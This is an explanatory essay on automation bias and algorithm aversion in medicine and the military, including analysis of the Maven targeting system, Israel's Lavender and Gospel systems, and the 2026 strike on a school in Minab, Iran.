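People also tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. A common way to measure the pull of advice is to ask for an estimate, give the advice and ask again:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are cancerous, then settles on 50% after seeing an AI's estimate of 60%, the pathologist has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The scale runs from 0, which means ignoring the advice, to 1, which means adopting it completely.

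In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to make such estimates for 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's prediction. The AI improved their performance overall. But experts who had been right on their own accepted wrong advice at a rate of about 7%, within the 6% to 11% range found in earlier medical studies. The AI's prediction influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did.

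People make a mistake when they give bad advice the same weight as good advice. Moving halfway towards advice is a good policy if the person and the adviser are equally accurate and make independent errors, though people normally move only about 30% of the way.

Evidence on whether time pressure increases reliance is mixed. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, cites Parasuraman and Manzey for the view that automation bias grows under the kind of stress typical of war. Rosbach and colleagues found that hurried experts relied more on the AI and ended up further from the truth when it misled them, but they were not misled more often. They also cite a study in which people under time pressure relied on automation less.

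*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research in which people deferred more to an AI if they saw its recommendation before making up their own minds. Physicians did too, especially when they saw a language model's explanation first.

Explanations can make over-reliance on software worse, even though they are meant to help people spot its mistakes. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites experiments on both sides and suggests what separates them: explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the answer easier than doing the task alone. A doctor can check a reason such as "the scan shows a fracture here" by looking at the scan, but a paragraph of plausible medical reasoning gives her little to check, so she may simply agree with it. A language model can also write equally fluent paragraphs for right and wrong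 answers, whereas a colleague who is guessing may hesitate or sound unsure.

Sánchez describes an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and reduced their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. Much of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general difficulty with judging advice, although an AI can advise far more people at once than a human expert can.

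### Experiments on military judgements

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues gave people a simulated drone mission and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. After the participant answered, a robot gave its opinion. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but its opinions were in fact random.

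| | Laboratory experiment (135 people) | Online experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed the decision whether to kill | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

A physically present robot influenced people no more than one on a screen, and humanlike conversation made only a small difference. People's initial confidence in their own answers mattered more. In the laboratory, those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started out 66% confident on average, compared with 49% for those who changed it.

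Holbrook and colleagues describe the participants as "dramatically disposed to overtrust", but the participants were less foolish than this suggests. Nobody told them whether they or the robot had been right in earlier rounds. In the online experiment they rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Suppose a participant who is right 72% of the time believes that the robot is right 80% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the participant is right is:

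(0.72 × 0.20) ÷ (0.72 × 0.20 + 0.28 × 0.80) = 39%

Changing the answer is reasonable if the robot is good at the task, but twelve rounds gave participants little chance to discover that it wasn't. A robot with 80% accuracy would have agreed with them in about 7.6 rounds, while the random one agreed in six. Their mistake was to assume that a machine built for the task must be good at it, and an army that issues software to its soldiers encourages that assumption.

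*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied who is most likely to make this mistake. About 9,000 adults in nine countries decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy. After each answer, they usually received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst, which could be right or wrong. The study combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one score. People with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with moderate scores and 16% for those with the highest.

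Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overestimate how much they know. The pattern fits, but they measured how often people changed their answers, regardless of whether the advice was right. A person who knows a lot about AI and rarely changes her answer may be rejecting bad advice, or she may be stubborn. The sample also included few real experts, since only 25 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

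Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. This time they separated right advice from wrong. In the easier rounds, where the pictures contained enough information to check the advice, cadets changed a right answer to a wrong one in 3.9% of all rounds, including those with good advice, and civilians did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

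Military education may explain the gap, but the cadets were also better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice questions right, while the civilians got 52%, little better than guessing between two answers. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. But the civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it in 2025. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission.

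### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Students and online volunteers imperfectly represent people who make such decisions for a living. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
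|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists lost almost half of their accuracy. However, no patient depended on these readings, and real screening software is wrong much less often. Rarer errors do less total harm, but each one may be harder to catch, because people become less watchful when a system is nearly always right. The effect in a working hospital could therefore be smaller or larger than in the experiment. A meta-analysis that Rosbach and colleagues cite found a much smaller average effect, with wrong computer advice making a wrong clinical decision 26% more likely.

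Some knowledge of AI does not seem to be enough to stop people relying too much on it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six suggestions.

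Doctors who were given error-free AI suggestions scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, while those given three flawed suggestions and three sound ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the sound suggestions worked equally well in both groups, the flawed ones lowered scores by about 28 points per case. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted the model, so not everyone saw the errors.

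The trial had no untrained group, as Sánchez points out, so the course may have helped, but not enough. It also had no group working without AI, so it shows that doctors did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but not whether they would have done better without AI.

Veeva's *automation bias in physician llm diagnostic reasoning*, a trial registration, lists diffusion of responsibility, fatigue and too much confidence in technology among the possible causes of doctors' overreliance on AI advice. People who share a decision may each feel less obliged to check it, but the trial's published results do not separate this cause from the others. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper by European transplant specialists, suggests a related motive, which is that a doctor may see an AI's recommendation as easier to defend than her own judgement. If the patient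 dies, she can point to the AI's recommendation if she followed it, but has to explain herself if she overruled it. She might therefore follow advice she privately doubts to protect herself, and training in spotting errors would not remove that motive.

### Rejecting good advice

People can also ignore machine advice that is better than human judgement. In a series of experiments in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and to choose whether to stake money on a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had seen the model make forecasts were less willing to choose it, although they had usually seen it outperform the human. They had also seen it make mistakes, and they lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made similar mistakes.

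In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. But national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. A general's long experience may make her less likely to follow advice, whether it is good or bad.

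Ignoring good machine advice can do harm in medicine. Sánchez describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors difficult written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 by itself scored 92%, so the doctors who used it gained almost nothing from a model that did much better than they did. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or they may not have known how to question the model, but the trial did not measure which. Newer models are considerably stronger than GPT-4, so ignoring their advice probably does more harm now.

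The doctors in Goh's study seem to have used the AI too little, while the doctors in Pakistan used it too much. The same person can do both. Someone who follows half of all advice, without being able to tell good advice from bad, relies too much on the bad advice and too little on the good. If she became more suspicious, she would follow less bad advice but also reject more good advice, because she still couldn't tell them apart.

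Kahn and colleagues report that cadets were less prone to automation bias than civilians but apparently just as prone to algorithm aversion, at about 45% of rounds in each group. That figure is probably much too high. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and about 44% of rounds included advice from an AI, which makes about 519 rounds with advice. Kahn and colleagues analysed 516. They describe these as rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet, but they seem to have included rounds in which it agreed. If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would have counted as averse to algorithms.

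People seem to resist machine advice more on moral questions. *Robots in the moral loop* describes a field study in which people facing a military dilemma received advice from a robot or a human. Those advised by the robot often questioned whether it could understand right and wrong, and some refused to trust its moral reasoning even when they agreed with it. However, this is evidence about what people say. Holbrook's participants let a robot change their minds about killing someone, perhaps because it seemed to be answering a question of fact, and they might well have expressed the same doubts beforehand.

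Aversion to machine advice is most likely when people have seen the machine fail, when it raises many false alarms, or when they consider themselves experts. Over-reliance is more likely when the machine has a good record, checking its advice takes a lot of work, and the person is unsure. Delayed feedback also makes over-reliance more likely, because people don't see the mistakes that would reduce their trust. For example, a Spanish police officer who never learns what happened after most VioGén ratings has few chances to lose trust in them.

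### Losing the skill to check

A person who relies on a machine for years may lose the ability to do the work without it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this deskilling and distinguishes it from never-skilling, in which a trainee does not acquire the ability, and mis-skilling, in which people learn the machine's mistakes. Some experimental evidence supports mis-skilling. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes three experiments in which people worked with a biased AI. In one, they continued to make the AI's characteristic error after the researchers had taken it away.

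The best-known evidence for deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025; summarised in Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight suspicious growths. In the three months before the software was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

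The study compared two periods rather than randomising patients, so anything else that changed between them could have affected the result. Zhou notes that the patients differed and that it is unclear how doctors selected some of them for unassisted examinations. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference cannot explain the fall. More seriously, the study did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of the searching. If they rushed because the clinic was busier, they would have found less even without any loss of skill. Advanced adenomas are the more dangerous kind, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

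By contrast, a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, reported that doctors' unassisted performance did not decline after the software arrived, and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. The study followed one centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched examinations. However, the team included developers of the software and studied no beginners.

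A letter about the same study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers without the software. It suggests that the software distracted them with trivial growths. The letter's full title states as fact that the software makes doctors find fewer invasive cancers, which an observational study can't prove. But if the distraction explanation is right, counting how many patients are found to have at least one adenoma is a poor way to judge whether AI helps doctors or harms their skills.

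Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer searches every frame for small growths can concentrate on other parts of the examination. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the software fails. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant their study to generate hypotheses and that proper trials should come next. Until then, the Polish result is a warning about an effect that has not been established.

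Commanders may lose skill in a similar way. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, argue from Aristotle that practical wisdom comes from repeated practice, so an officer who habitually defers to software will become worse at moral judgement even if the software is accurate. The argument is plausible, but it needs evidence that checking a recommendation exercises less judgement than making a decision from scratch. They offer no experiment, and one would be hard to design because there is no agreed measure of moral judgement comparable to counting adenomas.

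### The Patriot and the Vincennes

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the computer of an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait classified an approaching object as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The object was a British Tornado jet returning from a mission. The battery sent an electronic query to check whether it was friendly but received no reply, probably because the aircraft's transponder had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 after the system mistook it for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

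Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and continued because the army normally favoured the automatic settings. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and that the army trained crews to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

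This was an error of commission, but it is hard to say that the crew should have known better. Waiting was the only check they had left, and if the missile had been real, waiting might have killed them. Their superiors were in a better position to see the danger. A Pentagon advisory board later noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Iraq had fired nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot defended. If the system had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile only once in 10,000 sorties, it would still have raised about four false alarms alongside nine true ones. Even with a system that accurate, a crew could have had good reason to doubt an alarm.

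Kahn and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure from automation bias. If soldiers trust a system too much because they are following the army's procedures, the people who wrote the procedures are at fault. A psychological test of the Patriot crew might have found nothing wrong with their judgement.

The Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, also had a trained crew and very little time, but investigators blamed the people and not the computer. The ship's system had recorded a civilian transponder code, but the crew had to work out for themselves what kind of aircraft it was. One of them also picked up a military code, probably from another plane on the ground at the airport. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as algorithm aversion, writing that the system identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this. That overstates what the system did,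 and nobody seems to have considered the computer's answer and decided to distrust it.

The writer P. W. Singer cites the same shooting as an example of people trusting a computer too much, because the ship's display labelled the airliner as an enemy fighter. The crew had entered that label, but once it was on the screen, it looked like information from the machine. Officers who might have questioned a nervous colleague had less reason to question the display.

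## What has AI-assisted targeting done in war?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. One of the American strikes that morning hit a primary school. Officials, journalists and former officers disagree about how far the software was to blame, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what Maven does between the arrival of a satellite picture and the launch of a missile.

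### How Maven finds and ranks targets

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how the current platform works. The platform first combines data on one map. In 2024, the version at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, such as drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the project, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting the data.

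Computer-vision models then search the images for objects such as vehicles and draw a yellow box around each one, and an analyst is supposed to confirm the label. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders can next generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and have the software rank them by importance. For each target, the software proposes a unit and a munition. The user compares the options by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack from the same screen. Afterwards the system goes through the damage reports and can produce a new list within minutes.

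In American practice, a human must approve every target, whether or not software proposed it. According to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), legal advisers review each target and a commander, usually of three-star rank, approves it.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the military uses AI mostly for unknown or moving targets. A detection model may find a missile launcher that appeared this morning, but a naval base that has stood for decades is listed in a database where an analyst once recorded what it was. For fixed targets like the base, Maven's information can be no more accurate than that record.

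Since late 2024 the platform has also included a language model, Anthropic's Claude. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, while Albergotti writes that it scans and summarises documents. The Post's sources say that Maven and Claude together turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. Defense One (2026) warns against describing Claude as the targeting system, since it is only one part of that system. The Pentagon has since moved to replace Claude, after Anthropic refused to drop its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

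On 9 March 2026, nine days after the school strike, the deputy secretary of defense ordered that Maven become a "program of record", a permanent program with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, said in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) that Maven had more than 25,000 accounts and that every regional command used it. CSIS suggests roughly 80,000 users, but that figure is only an extrapolation from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

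### What the accuracy figures measure

The best-known accuracy figures are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Livingstone (2026) repeats in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Vision models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are weak evidence of how accurate the system that the United States used in Iran was. They show that the Pentagon was already fielding the software when it was clearly less accurate than the people it assisted.

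A correct detection can also lead to the wrong target. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) retells a case from Manson's book. During the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, Barakat, says that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is true, Maven's detection was correct, but the commander also needed to know who was in the vehicle.

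The law of war requires an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians, and early versions could not help much with that. Manson says that Microsoft, one of the companies that wrote detection models, once gave up on finer categories and had its model label everything as either a person or a vehicle. The label "person" does not distinguish a fighter from a civilian. An object may cover as few as three pixels.

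### Lavender and the Gospel

The most detailed allegations about how officers handle a machine's recommendations concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. The officers described Lavender, a system that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It was trained on data about known members and searched for people with similar traits, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant or often changing phones. The officers said its list of suspected members held 37,000 people at its height.

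According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found that about 90% were right, and then let staff rely on the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Because the armed groups' fighters are men, this check would catch a woman listed by mistake, but it would miss most of the errors the officers described, such as a man with the same name as a fighter, a policeman with a similar pattern of contacts or someone who had inherited a fighter's phone.

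The 90% is a positive predictive value, so if the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people listed were not militants. The public record does not show how many of those the army attacked. Reviewing the whole list at 20 seconds per name would take one person about 206 hours, or five weeks of work, compared with about 18 years at an hour per name.

Better software would have prevented only some of the deaths the officers described. They said the army accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior militant, and often struck men at home because another program, Where's Daddy?, reported when they arrived there. Suppose an army carries out 100 such strikes, 10 of them on men wrongly identified as militants, and each strike kills five bystanders. Of the 500 bystanders killed, 450 die in strikes on correctly identified militants, and a perfectly accurate target list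 would not prevent those deaths. People had decided how many civilian deaths to accept for each junior militant, and the software made it possible to apply that decision thousands of times.

The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The two descriptions of the software differ less than they seem to, because officers with 20 seconds to check a name and orders to find more targets can treat a cross-referenced database as a target list. The main disagreement is over what the analysts did. Records of how long they spent on each name and how many they rejected would do much to settle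 it, but the army has not published any.

A second system, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures instead of people. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said it produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, while the army had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza. The army wrote on its website in November 2023 that it aimed for a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the analyst's identification. As with the VioGén ratings that Spanish police nearly always accepted, agreement alone proves little, because analysts who see the recommendation first can produce a perfect match by approving everything.

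Nadibaidze and colleagues, who review the reports on both systems, caution that outsiders can rarely tell exactly what role such software played in a particular attack. Abraham's evidence is the consistent testimony of six insiders, which deserves to be taken seriously but is anonymous and covers only the parts of the army where they served.

### The school in Minab

The Minab strike is better documented than any single attack in Gaza that journalists have linked to Lavender. The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in Minab, a town in southern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz. Its building had once belonged to the base. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened, a sports field was laid out on the asphalt, and the walls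 were painted blue and pink. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* shows that the school also had a lively website.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an American analyst noticed the change to the building in 2019 but recorded it in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. As war approached, the Defense Intelligence Agency passed the building to Central Command labelled as military, and officers there used the data to create the strike coordinates.

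Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) describes the morning of the attack, which was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40, and school staff phoned parents to collect their children. One man picked up his ten-year-old son and offered two young relatives a lift, but they were waiting for their own father. The man heard the explosions ten minutes later. Another father, Abdollah Karyanipak, told the Post that he was standing outside the front door when the first missile threw him backwards. His two sons, aged seven and eight, died.

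The provincial governor said the strike happened at about 10:45, but Karyanipak says he did not reach the school until about 11:20. The number of missiles is also uncertain. A UN fact-finding mission counted two cruise missiles that hit the school, Just Security describes three strikes, and the Associated Press could not verify the number.

Iranian state media reported around 150 deaths by the next day and 168 soon afterwards. In March, Iranian officials also gave a figure of at least 175. Airwars, a London group that records civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name and puts the total between 157 and 168. Those it named were 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults, including 26 staff and five parents. The UN mission also reported 157 dead, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

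The evidence that the missiles were American is very strong. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the adjacent base, no other country in the war uses Tomahawks, and officials told The New York Times in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. But President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the officer in charge of the inquiry submitted findings to Central Command in April. The Pentagon had still not published them by 26 November, when O'Connor (2026) reviewed the war in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

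### Human error or too much trust in the software?

Everything the public knows about the inquiry's findings comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously. Their accounts fall into two groups.

| | Human error over a target chosen in advance | Over-reliance on Maven |
|---|---|---|
| How the school became a target | It was probably on a list that analysts had built up over decades | Records still called it a military site, and Maven recommended it for the first day |
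| Why nobody noticed | Analysts missed changes in satellite images and failed to use public information | Some Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much |
| Who says so | Former officers, people familiar with the campaign, and officials briefed on the early inquiry | People involved in the internal review, speaking to Bloomberg |
| When | March 2026 | September 2026 |

Albergotti reports the strongest form of the human-error account, that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because a program could have found the school by comparing old and new images or searching the internet. A former senior defence official told the Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list. The New York Times recalls a precedent that involved no AI. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps to locate a Yugoslav arms agency, and American aircraft bombed the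 Chinese embassy in Belgrade instead, killing three people. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, likewise groups Minab with the 2015 attack on a hospital in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike in Kabul that killed ten.

Bloomberg's later report gives the software a larger role in the strike. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the old label entered Maven, Maven listed the school among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day, and staff trusted the list too much. Work on such lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site. A French summary, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, blames Palantir's AI for the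 strike in its headline, but its text lists excessive use of Maven, poor intelligence and outdated images as contributing causes. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

The later account deserves somewhat more weight because its sources took part in the review, while the March reports appeared before the review was finished. But anonymous sources may be protecting their colleagues, and both the people who maintain the target databases and those who promote Maven have a reason to blame the other group's system.

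The two accounts are mostly compatible. Whatever happened later, people had mislabelled the building and failed to correct the label. It is unclear whether Maven made that old mistake more likely to end in a strike. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but this fits either account, because a person who approves whatever appears on the screen also makes the final decision.

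One reported detail fits neither account well. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes a CNN investigation in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike. If so, commanders accepted the software's targets but ignored its warnings, choosing the faster option both times, which is different from trusting the software too much in general.

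Automation bias was therefore probably not the whole cause, though it may explain some of what happened at lower levels. As Albergotti points out, a reviewer who saw only a current photograph and a military label had little reason to doubt either. Under the strict definition, a person over-relies on a system only if they could have known better. The military as a whole could have known better from the 2019 note, the school's website and the alerts, but it is much less clear that the person who checked the list could have in the time available.

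Several facts that would settle the matter are still unknown. The Pentagon has not disclosed who approved the school as a target, whether anyone did the vetting that American doctrine treats as optional, or whether the site was already on the first day's list before Maven recommended it. Planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, and it is unclear whether the school was one of them. Israel says it had no part in the strike, although many locations on the two countries' lists came from Israeli intelligence.

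Palantir declined to comment when the Post asked about the strike. Its public statements about the war have been about productivity. Albergotti found no sign that the company or the military wants to take people out of the decision altogether, though people familiar with Palantir's plans say the company expects language models to do more of the planning.

### What the pace did to checking

A rate of 1,000 targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but reviewers could have had longer to consider the school, because many people work at once and they prepare most fixed targets before a war. Even if all the checking had happened that day, ten reviewers on duty at all times could have spent about 14 minutes on each target.

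Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, gave more worrying figures in a Bloomberg interview replayed by Democracy Now!. He said that planning for about 1,000 targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months. In the Iran war, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Fifty people working for six months put in about 50,000 hours, or 50 hours per target. One person working twelve hours a day for two weeks puts in 168 hours, or about five minutes for each of 2,000 targets.

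Sankar was advertising a product and may have exaggerated. Planners also used to spend much of the time Maven saves moving data between eight or nine separate systems, which protected nobody. But they must have spent some of those 50 hours looking at the target. A planner who spends days on a building may notice children in the yard, even if it is nobody's job to look for them. When software removes the slow work, the military loses these accidental checks and has to replace them with deliberate ones.

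ProPublica reports that around 200 people had worked on reducing civilian harm before the Trump administration cut about 90% of the programme in 2025. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, though the command refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign. Before a war, these staff would have mapped civilian life around likely targets and updated the no-strike list of schools and hospitals that commanders must not attack. Wes Bryant, who worked in the programme, told the Associated Press that this list was well known to be out of date.

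The United States also chose to rush. The Patriot crew who shot down a British jet in 2003 had about a minute to decide because the object on their radar might have been a missile aimed at them. The strike on the school had no such deadline, because the building could not move and the United States decided when the war would start. Checking each of 1,000 targets for an hour would have taken 25 people one working week. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

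Rare mistakes become likely when an air force strikes enough targets. If one entry in a thousand on a target list is a civilian building labelled as military, an air force that strikes 50 entries in a day has about a 5% chance of hitting at least one such building. At 1,000 strikes, the chance is 63%. By the White House's count, American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. With one error per thousand, the expected number of such mistakes would be about 13.

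Faster strikes also use up the good targets. One of Abraham's sources said that officers in Gaza were constantly pressed for more targets after they had run out. According to the officers, the number of people on Lavender's list depended on where the army set the threshold for inclusion. In Iran, the head of Central Command reportedly told Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted. There is no public evidence that he then accepted weaker targets, but an army that measures success by the number of strikes has an incentive to do so. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

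### Somalia before and after Maven

Minab is one strike, so it cannot show whether AI makes targeting better or worse on average. Shabibi's analysis for Airwars, published in November 2026, covers a longer record of strikes in Somalia. According to Manson, Maven's models arrived at the country's Baledogle airbase in December 2017, when the United States had been fighting the insurgent group al-Shabaab there for over a decade. The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes the models assisted, so Shabibi could not compare those with the rest and instead compared civilian harm before and after the models arrived. Harm increased, and Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced it.

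This is useful evidence against the promise, which several of Maven's founders believed, that Maven would protect civilians. It is much weaker evidence that Maven caused the increase, because other things changed at about the same time. President Trump relaxed the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017. US Africa Command announced 35 strikes in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. If each strike had remained as dangerous to civilians as before, total harm would have risen by 80% over those two years. Human rights groups also investigated Somalia more closely from 2019, so part of the apparent increase may be harm that would have gone unrecorded earlier.

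Maven may have led to some of the additional strikes by finding targets that analysts would have missed. But political decisions can change the number of strikes just as much. ProPublica cites counts of 21 American strikes in Somalia in 2024 and at least 125 in the first year of Trump's second term, long after Maven's arrival. Reported deaths, of fighters and civilians together, rose from 189 to as many as 359, while deaths per strike fell from nine to about three. Whether the strikes seem to have become deadlier or safer therefore depends on whether one looks at total deaths or deaths per strike.

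A fairer test would use harm per strike as well as the total, and compare Somalia with a similar conflict that did not have the software:

effect of Maven ≈ (change in harm per strike in Somalia) − (change in harm per strike in the other conflict)

The subtraction removes anything that affected both places, such as a new president's general policy, but not causes specific to Somalia, such as the local change of rules. Good comparisons are also scarce, since Maven reached Iraq and Syria in the same month. With only about 50 strikes a year, one missile that kills a family can change the annual rate considerably.

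### Has AI reduced civilian harm?

No public evidence shows that AI-assisted targeting has made target selection more accurate. The Brennan Center says many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but its evidence concerns speed and staffing. In exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in 2003. That comparison doesn't show how many of the smaller group's targets would have been civilian sites such as schools.

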